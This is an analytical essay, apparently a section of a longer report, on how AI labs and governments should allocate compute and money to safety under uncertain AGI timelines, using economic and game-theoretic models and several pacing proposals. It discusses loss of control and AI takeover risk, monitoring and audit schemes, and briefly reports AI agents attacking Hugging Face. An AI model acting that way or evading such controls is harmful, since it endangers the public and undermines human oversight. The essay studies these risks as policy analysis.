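Suppose that a set of measures costs $100 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm if AGI arrives early. The measures are worth buying if the chance of early AGI is above 5 percent. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10 percent and an enthusiast who puts it at 65 percent should both buy them, despite their disagreement. But if the measures would prevent only a tenth of that harm, the threshold rises to 50 percent and the sceptic should refuse. If half the money would go on things that are useful whether or not AGI arrives early, the threshold falls to 25 percent, which is still too high for the sceptic. So the decision depends on the forecast mainly when a measure is expensive and its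 value is doubtful.

Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution, because someone can always defend the next dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The formula guards against this only if people apply it to each new measure separately, so that the next $100 million has to prevent enough harm of its own to justify spending it. They also expect people to underestimate c, because everyone notices a disaster that follows a failure to prepare, but nobody can count the inventions that a badly written rule prevented or the start-ups that could not afford to comply with it.

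The benefit is uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready. For those measures, b would be close to zero, however severe the catastrophe. The asymmetry is therefore a better argument for measures that people can finish quickly than for preparation in general.

### Present harms, false alarms and hype

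Money and staff used to prepare for AGI are not available for problems people have now. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, current problems such as discrimination, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than catastrophic risks.

This objection is strongest when the same people could do either job. A tester who spends a month looking for signs of scheming can't spend it studying how a chatbot affects people in distress. The objection is weaker against moving engineers from product features to safety, since those engineers weren't working on discrimination or surveillance. The two kinds of work also overlap. GPT-4o's flattery, which according to Transformer may have played a significant role in several suicides, was both a present harm and a failure to make a model behave as its developer intended.

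Safety advocates could lose credibility if their predictions fail. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues consider such revisions healthy, and note that 2030 is still much earlier than the dates of 2050 or later that were common five years before. But a politician who remembers only "2027" may discount the next warning, even if it rests on better evidence.

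Some of this damage is avoidable. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by a certain year thinks it probably won't arrive by then. If the public hears only the year, even a good forecast will usually look like a false alarm. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists keeping the single date and discarding the error bars among the common mistakes. Advocates could also point out that people who said there was plenty of time have had to revise that view. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner recalls a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036.

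Dropping dates and talking only about present dangers can also backfire. Toner suspects that some people who mainly fear an AI takeover talk about terrorists and hackers because it sounds more respectable. They then appear to want permanent, intrusive controls on everyone's use of AI, and they lose credibility they might have kept by stating their fears plainly.

Talk of imminent AGI also helps the companies building it, because the prospect justifies their enormous valuations. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that even "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and his co-authors used it in a 1950s grant proposal to tie together diverse research problems, and Bender denies that it has ever referred to a coherent set of technologies.

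Bender may be right about the term, but a program that can break into a company's network is dangerous whatever it is called. A company's financial interest in a claim is a reason to look for outside evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

A more practical problem with hype is that forecasts can affect the date they predict. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that became a target for the industry. Predictions of early AGI attract money and talented staff, and a safety campaign that repeats them may help a lab fund more capability research. Campaigners could reduce this risk by basing their case on what models have already done, although an alarming test result can also impress investors.

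### Measures for every timeline

Sarma and colleagues distinguish measures that would be valuable whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an entirely different technical route. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with most AGI forecasters about nearly everything else, have a list of "no regret" policies that overlaps with it. Both would support

- research into AI's risks,
- better ways to track what AI can do and give early warning of danger,
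- more technical expertise in government,
- cooperation between countries.

Narayanan and Kapoor add requirements to report harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

Inside a lab, the equivalents are tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring, security and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised. Security is perhaps the safest choice, since a lab would regret the theft of a model that is good at hacking now and the theft of something close to AGI later. An executive could therefore move some product engineers to security without deciding whether Shane Legg or the sceptics are right.

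Other measures make sense only under certain timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that imposing strict safety requirements in the near term relies on the assumption that AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs relies on the assumption that it is not. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* treats a pause in AI development as a measure for every timeline because the demand is the same however far AI has advanced. The effects of a pause would still depend on how advanced AI was, and in some of Bostrom's examples the best length for a pause changed with the timeline.

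For safety measures that depend on when AGI arrives, Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which events would prompt a review, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many milestones whose meaning people disputed at the time. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, which is a slightly different measure, but that share had been rising fast enough that a review could be due within months. A lab that waits until then will be deciding when pressure from its rivals is greatest. If it wants to move a large share of its chips from customers or its next model to safety work before such an event, it will need an estimate of how likely early AGI is.

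## How much should safety receive, and who should give it up?

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and two dozen co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable with spending on capabilities, and noted that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They chose a third as a judgement about balance and did not calculate it from the size of the risk or from what the extra money would achieve.

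Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the week the company reported. That share isn't strictly comparable to a third of a budget for safety and "ethical use," because a budget also includes salaries and "ethical use" includes work that Anthropic would not count. Still, Anthropic would probably have to multiply safety's share several times to reach a third.

### What would people pay to be safer?

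Charles Jones, the economist whose earlier model weighed growth against extinction, started from the risk itself in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His reasoning begins with what people already pay for safety. Americans behave as though preventing one expected death is worth about $10 million, which is more than a hundred times the country's annual income per person. Sparing someone a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth 1 percent of $10 million, or more than a year's income. If people have T years in which to pay, the most they should be willing to spend each year is

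share of income = (risk removed × value of a life in years of income) / T

If the risk of death is 1 percent and a life is worth 100 years of income, avoiding that risk is worth one year of income. Paying that over 20 years takes 5 percent of income a year, while paying it over two years takes 50 percent.

At that price people would only just accept the bargain. The best amount is lower, because the first dollars buy the most safety. People should stop when the last dollar removes a dollar's worth of risk:

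fall in risk per extra dollar × value of a life = 1

Multiplying both sides by total spending gives

total spending = E × remaining risk × value of a life

where E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If E is 0.2 and the remaining risk is 1 percent, each person should spend a fifth of a year's income in total. That is 1 percent a year over 20 years, or 10 percent a year over two.

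This is a simplified form of Jones's condition. In his full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile under most of the assumptions he tried, even for people who care nothing about future generations. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

A nearer deadline raises the yearly rate but not the total, because people have to fit the same total into fewer years. If money buys less safety when it is spent in a hurry, E falls and so does the total. Funders with tens of billions of dollars and two years already face this difficulty.

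One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than seven times what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. So Jones's estimate supports much more safety spending than any lab could provide by reallocating its own chips, and most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### One lab, three uses for its chips

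In autumn 2026 Gan modelled whether a lab should take extra chips for safety from customers or from capability research. The model covers only the takeoff, the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms the best human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At the start, capability research has 50 percent of the lab's compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months, so a group whose share stays constant still gets more chips.

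The speed of capability research depends on how many chips it has and how good the current model is, since a better model does research faster. For a given model,

speed of research ∝ √(research share × total compute)

Halving the research share therefore cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it was, not to 50 percent. To find the new finishing date, we need the amount of research that a full-speed lab completes in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the accumulated research by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At month 18 this is 1.83. A lab with half the research share works at 1/√2 of the speed, so it finishes when

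2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2

which gives t = 22.1. Halving capability research delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months, because the slower lab does its later work when chips are more plentiful. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge lowers the danger at every later moment. Gan writes the hazard, the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, as

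hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of each advance × speed) × e^(−knowledge)

The first danger grows with the time a lab spends at a given level of capability, because a dangerous model has more chances to do harm. The second comes from training a stronger model, and slowing down doesn't change its total. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion. At the 5 percent share, about eight months of safety research halves the hazard.

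Half of that learning needs no dedicated chips, for example when staff study the models they already run. The other half depends on safety's share of chips and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share only doubles the pace of that half. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up safety learning overall by about a fifth.

If a lab takes these extra chips from customers, capability research stays at 50 percent and every advance arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking them from capability research instead delays every later advance. Doubling safety's share this way would delay the end of the takeoff by about eighteen days. Safety researchers would have longer to learn before each advance, but the lab would also spend longer with each dangerous model, and customers would wait longer for better models.

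### Whose chips are cheaper to take?

To compare the two sources, Gan measures the downside of each by the value of the service that customers lose. A chip moved from capability research to safety removes about 25 percent more hazard than one moved from customers, because of the extra time. But customers may also lose more, depending on what happens after the takeoff.

Once the takeoff ends, the lab no longer needs the chips it used for capability research. If customers can use all of them immediately, their share of the chips rises from 45 to 95 percent, and they lose a month of much better service for every month of delay. Gan calculates that, in this case, taking chips from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard per unit of service lost, compared with 0.062 for taking them from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, perhaps because the lab designed those data centres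 for training, they lose little from a delay. Taking chips from research then removes 0.111 units of hazard per unit of service lost, which is more than taking them from customers would.

If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's chips after the takeoff, the lab gives up less by taking extra safety compute from customers than from capability research. Below 63.5 percent, it gives up less by taking that compute from capability research.

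At least for a modest sacrifice, it makes little difference whether safety's extra compute comes only from customers or also from capability research. In the main example, the lab may reduce the value of customers' service during the takeoff by 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth. If it takes chips only from customers and keeps the shares constant, it can raise safety to 14.8 percent of its compute and leave customers 35.2 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 58 percent. Varying safety's share over time lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of service. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

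The best schedule starts by giving safety more than a third of all compute and reduces that share to 5 percent by the halfway point. A simpler schedule does almost as well, giving safety about 26 percent until AI has made 30 percent of its advance in capability and 5 percent afterwards, which brings the risk to 52 percent. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Moving chips to safety early also takes less away from products, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful to customers.

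This counts against leaving safety research until AI can do most of it. Gan finds that the productivity of safety research must rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff before it could make sense to shift safety's share, relative to customers', towards the end. Nobody knows how much it would rise, but advocates of automated safety research hope for far more than threefold.

### Where the 75 percent comes from

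The starting risk of 75 percent is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and also adopted that group's judgement that stricter safety rules would reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated those rules as a twelve-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. So the model doesn't provide independent evidence that AI is this dangerous or that safety research works this well.

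If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the same front-loaded plan reduces it to 14 percent, and the funding threshold stays at 63.5 percent. The starting risk affects how much the extra safety is worth but not who should give up chips. Both results assume that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the most advanced models remain dangerous afterwards, the total risk could be far higher, though the threshold would barely change.

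The size of the sacrifice is also an assumption, so a lab can't determine from the model how much safety should receive. The next table shows the results with higher limits on customers' losses, assuming customers can use all the freed chips after the takeoff.

| Value of service customers may lose during the takeoff | Risk if only customers give up chips | Risk if capability research may too |
|---|---|---|
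| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

Anyone who believed these numbers would find it hard to justify stopping at 11.5 percent. By Jones's reasoning, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth more than a year's income, and the first step in the table cuts the risk of catastrophe by 24 points while giving up about two months of AI services. A loss of control might not kill everyone, but the trade would still be worthwhile unless the catastrophe were extremely mild.

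We can also apply the model to the one-third proposal. Safety and capability research together start with 55 percent of the lab's compute, so safety gets a third of that, or 18.3 percent, and capability research drops to 36.7 percent. Customers keep their 45 percent. Gan's equations then give a takeoff of 19.8 months and a risk of about 47 percent. Customers lose none of their current chips, but they wait almost two months longer for the freed chips. If they could have used all of those chips, the delay is as bad for them as losing a third of their service during the takeoff. Taking chips from customers and keeping the shares constant would reduce the risk to 41 percent for about the same loss to them. So a lab could bear Bengio's third in this scenario, but taking it all from capability research would not give the most safety for what customers lose.

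### What changes the answer

Some plausible changes to the assumptions in the main example determine who should give up chips first, regardless of what customers can do with the chips later. Each row of this table changes one assumption, and the third column shows the result.

| Assumption | Changed to | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute: 50% | More than 64% | Capability research |
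| | Less than 42% | Customers |
| Speed of research rises with compute to the power 0.5 | Less than 0.31 | Capability research |
| | More than 0.85 | Customers |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated chips: 50% | 90% | Capability research |
| Service customers may lose: 11.5% | More than about 30% | Capability research |

Losing a chip does little to slow capability research when it already uses most of them, but it hurts customers more the fewer they have left. How much safety should receive, and from whom, also depends on how quickly customers stop benefiting from extra compute, which is partly a choice about how to value their service.

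The power is one of the few numbers here that other people have estimated. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress rises with research compute to the power 0.45, close to Gan's one half, and with labour to the power 0.55. But AI increasingly does that labour, and it also runs on research chips. A lab that loses chips therefore loses both experiments and AI labour, so the true power may move towards 1 as AI takes over the work. At a power of 1, halving the research share would delay the end of the takeoff by 5.4 months instead of 4.1, and in Gan's main example the lab would lose less by taking compute from customers than from research.

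The length of the takeoff hardly changes the funding threshold, which is 60.6 percent for a nine-month takeoff, 63.5 percent for eighteen months and 60.9 percent for three years. In a longer takeoff, each point of compute taken from research causes a longer delay, but customers who give up chips also go without them for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. Two executives who disagree about how fast takeoff will be could therefore agree on whose chips to take. The model doesn't include the date when takeoff begins.

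### Why Anthropic's accounts point to research

In early 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. That share is above the 64 percent switching point, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. The 2025 figure, at least 62 percent, was just below that point.

But not all of the 73 percent is capability research. Capability research gets between 50 and 80 percent under the assumptions used earlier to estimate Anthropic's safety share. That range gives some support to Gan's conclusion but doesn't establish it.

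Gan's second argument doesn't depend on the exact share. Anthropic told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". It seems to be selling less service than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. So it must value using a chip for research more than the money it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. Someone who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value that research less and trim it before rationing customers any further.

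For an executive, the model's biggest omission is that it measures service but not money. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has signed chip contracts worth about $800 billion. Gan reasonably treats a lab's chip supply as fixed during a takeoff, because labs commit to chips years ahead, but the lab must still pay for them. It could lose the revenue it needs for those payments if it took chips from customers, whereas taking them from research would not reduce sales until its models fell behind. This strengthens the case for cutting research first.

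### Giving customers more

Dean and Larsen go much further in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 proposal. They would cap the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research and let the lab use the rest for customers and safety. Their example compares a lab before and after the cap.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers in ways that also produce training data | 2% | 1% |
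| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with little or no effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety research and the classifiers together rise from 8 to 22 percent of compute, and customers get more than twice as many chips as before. A lab can therefore give more compute to safety without giving less to customers. Users could have faster answers, higher limits and lower prices, although they would wait longer for a better model.

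Customers would probably use much of the extra capacity, since OpenAI was too short of chips in September to accept everyone who wanted its most expensive plan. But a lab might not earn much more from them. Gan cites research finding that when the price of AI output falls by 1 percent, the amount people buy rises by just over 1 percent in the short run. If a lab had to cut its prices to sell two and a half times as much, its revenue would barely change. Shareholders would gain very little from a change that helped customers a great deal, which may be why labs haven't made it already.

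Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement central to a fast takeoff, by a year. As a rough check, Gan's equation implies that cutting capability research from 66 to 15 percent of compute would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about nine months. Cutting it to the 20 percent in Dean and Larsen's example would add about seven months. Both results are the same order of magnitude as their one-year estimate, and the delays are surprisingly short for a policy that removes more than two thirds of the compute for capability research.

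They think a year would most likely not prevent an AI takeover by itself, so governments should use the time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

A milder version would wait for evidence of danger. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. If a lab crossed one, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to customers, new applications or safety. This avoids slowing down too early. But by the time a lab crosses one, its AI may be improving so fast that arguing about the measurement for a few months would use up most of the time available.

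### Where does capability research begin?

Any rule of this kind requires somebody to decide what counts as capability research, and labs would have a strong interest in the decision. The decision is hardest for work that improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that taught models to correct their own mistakes would make them safer to rely on but also better at AI research.

Dean and Larsen would count as capability research anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield explain that a strict rule makes sense because the restrictions must slow AI progress substantially, even after companies relabel their projects, and experts must be able to agree on individual cases. They reject the simplest definition that would do this, which counts everything an AI company does, because it would leave no room for safety work and because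 giving outsiders access to AI spreads power and knowledge. In doubtful cases, they would rather call harmless work capability research than let real capability research through. They also ignore projects that use few chips.

That approach suits someone whose main aim is to slow AI down, but it hinders safety research. The method for correcting mistakes would count toward the same cap as training the next model. A lab might then have plenty of chips for monitoring and evaluation but few for making models better behaved, which often improves them in other ways too.

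In Gan's model, the same uncertainty leads to a different mistake when a regulator must fix the lab's shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tried thirteen possibilities. In the ten where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, the risk under the fixed shares was within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest an informed regulator could have achieved with constant shares from the same options. In the other three, where it does, the gap was as large as 5.9 points in the main example. Safety work then makes up for some of the delay and customers lose less than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have given it a larger share. A regulator can therefore set a share for safety without knowing how productive the research will be, but needs to know how much of it also makes models stronger.

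Someone also has to check the classification. In Dean and Larsen's plan, a lab would log every job on its chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. They admit that this basic version isn't robust enough against a lab determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six points of the lab's total compute, a lab with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, its research would then go about 18 percent faster than it would at the cap.

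An earlier proposal from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested that a lab spend at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The lab would have to publish all the code and results from its safety work, with few exceptions, so that auditors would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors. But publishing some genuine safety research would also help competitors, or help attackers get round a lab's defences, so the proposal's success might depend heavily on the exceptions.

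Not all proposals restrict chips. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published the company's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. This scheme doesn't require anyone to sort research into categories. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a lab could make its models far more capable without crossing a limit.

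A lab could also agree to a deployment lag, which means using only older models for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a lag, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when new models would be doing most of the research. Lifland and Dean would ideally have both.

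SB 27, a bill in California's legislature, would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. From July 2027, a state office could also set a minimum for safety. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but fear it will come too late. The cap would start on April 1, 2027, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is May 2027, with his co-workers' dates later that year. Independent checks of how developers divide their compute would not begin until October 2028.

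## Can one company change its priorities while its rivals do not?

SB 27 would bind all the largest developers at once. Until a law like it takes effect, a lab that devotes more of its chips to safety does so alone, and a rival may overtake it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow by themselves. Game theory helps explain why companies can each choose less safety than they all want.

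### Two firms in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, which is how fast it could go with no precautions at all. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so

score = c − s

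and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team minds losing to a careful rival as much as it minds the disaster.

Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.8 and firm B 0.6, both know this, and e is 1. If both take every precaution, A wins with a score of −0.2 to B's −0.4, and its AI is certainly safe. But B gets nothing from A's win. By cutting its safety to 0.7, B would raise its score to −0.1 and win, with a 70 percent chance that all goes well. A then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and B cuts again, until B has no safety left to give up and scores 0.6. A can still win, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, but only by cutting its safety to just under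 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

The contest to cut safety ends sooner when enmity (e) is lower. If e is 0.5, B stops cutting when its own safety is 0.2 and A's is 0.4, because B values winning with a 20 percent chance of safety no more than A winning with a 40 percent chance. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

The next table shows the average chance of disaster under the same rules, with μ and e both set to 1 and capabilities drawn at random.

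| What the firms know | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Their own capability, or everyone's | 67% | 83% | 91% |

Additional rivals raise the risk because each firm is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Knowledge of firms' capabilities also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that learns it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning, while in this example even the strongest firm chooses no more safety than it would have chosen without knowing its strength. When every firm's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between firms, and two evenly matched firms choose almost no safety.

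The advantage of skill, μ, also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, using a later version of the model, that when μ is higher, a firm probably has to sacrifice a smaller part of its score to be safe. If μ were 2 instead of 1, two firms that knew nothing about their positions would take every precaution.

This model does not include dates, so a near date for AGI changes nothing by itself. It matters if it makes the firms more certain of their relative positions, or if they are close together as they near AGI. Being close together is the dangerous case, and Dario Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

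The Armstrong model's harshest assumption is that safety work always slows development. In practice, customers pay for some of that work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. It also finds that AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, which customers cannot observe in a product. The model therefore describes work against AI takeover better than work against a chatbot's mistakes. Its firms also choose only once, so none can reward another's restraint.

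### Racing for something that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race even though they would prefer that nobody reached AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same industry-wide resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

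They also find a critical market size, above which a firm races even though it expects to lose, rather than gain, from the achievement of AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose the winner of a safe race gets 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 50, and each outcome has a 50 percent chance. With n equal firms, the arrival of AGI is worth this much to each of them:

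0.5 × 100/n − 0.5 × 50 = 50/n − 25

A single firm expects to gain 25. Two firms break even, which makes two the critical size. With ten firms each expects to lose 20, but a firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe that the other nine might cause and expects to lose 25. All ten carry on. (In the Chicago model the risk itself also rises with the number of firms, which makes things worse.)

The critical size affects what governments should do about chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, more resources may make them safer, because they can work on safety as well as speed. A tax on computing power could then increase the risk. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, although this would also concentrate power, which worried Taylor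 and MacAskill.

In this model, if one company credibly commits to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and everyone may end up better off. A promise that the company can withdraw when the race gets close is not credible.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

One might hope that firms would hold back if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Tan, a finance researcher, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, with nearly the whole prize going to whoever deploys first. A simplified version of the reasoning takes three lines. Let V be the prize, p the chance of catastrophe and D its cost to each player. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, then

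deploying first is worth (1 − p)V − pD

waiting is worth −pD

and the difference is (1 − p)V

The damage from a catastrophe, D, therefore doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose the prize V is 100, the probability of catastrophe p is 30 percent and D is 1,000. If the rival deploys, deploying is worth −230 and waiting −300, so the player deploys, though both players would have been better off if neither had. If D were 10,000, both options would be far worse, but deploying would still be better by 70. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. For the same reason, he expects smaller disasters to do little to deter deployment, since they leave the prize intact.

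Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. The first is liability, which would make the player that deploys pay for the harm. It closes the region when it reaches 2D, the total harm to both players. Tan accepts that no court could collect after an extinction, but he thinks the threat would still deter people beforehand. The second is to share the prize. In the simplified version, neither player would gain by hurrying if the loser received half the prize. A windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, is one way to do this.

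Tan's result depends on the rival deploying no matter what the other player does. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), apparently by Fudenberg and Koh, also allows for restraint. In its model, two firms advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is beyond what that research can handle. In one equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader runs ahead to a chosen distance and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, they both pause when they are not too far beyond the safe level, but race if they are well past it.

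Perpetual racing can be an equilibrium of the same game, even if safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities can. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

Tan finds that a greater danger doesn't slow the race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can stop one. The results differ because in Tan's game the rival launches anyway, so waiting prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader who stops keeps the frontier, and therefore the danger, where it is until somebody catches up. A real lab with a three-month lead is in Fudenberg and Koh's situation for about three months and may then be in Tan's.

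A nearer AGI date strengthens the incentive to hurry in Tan's version. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a prize ten years away is worth 39 percent of its full value today, and a prize two years away is worth 83 percent. A nearer disaster also counts for more, but the disaster no longer affects the comparison. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a different reason for concern. If labs wait until their AI systems are far beyond what safety research can handle, they may have passed the point where two evenly matched firms would both agree to stop.

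How seriously to take this competitive pressure depends mostly on whether the first company to reach AGI wins nearly everything. The industry has not worked that way so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had the best model at times, and both sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. But executives' expectations of AGI matter more, and several have said they expect it to change everything.

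These models include a tradeoff between safety and speed but leave out customers. They explain why a lab may fear taking chips from capability research. They explain much less well why a lab would refuse to take engineers from a shopping feature, since the lab would lose some revenue but its position in the race would not soon change.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is not binding and contains no commitments that could be verified. But it is evidence to each company that many employees of its rivals would also accept a slower race, which is useful when every company assumes the others would keep racing.

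Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too simple for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. That is possible with today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

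Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It could not do the same for the limits, which Amodei says are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

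Evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules and report incidents. They do not change how the company divides its chips, though they could make a promise to change that division more believable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) records that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but their approval was easy to give, and no one else had to slow down as a result.

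On November 30, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training that was too risky. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

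Such a law would bind every American frontier lab, so it would remove most of the fear of falling behind in the race models. During the wait, capability researchers would keep all their chips but work with an older AI assistant. This would slow progress, and how much would depend on how much of the research AI is doing. A ban on risky training would free chips, but the outline doesn't reserve them for safety.

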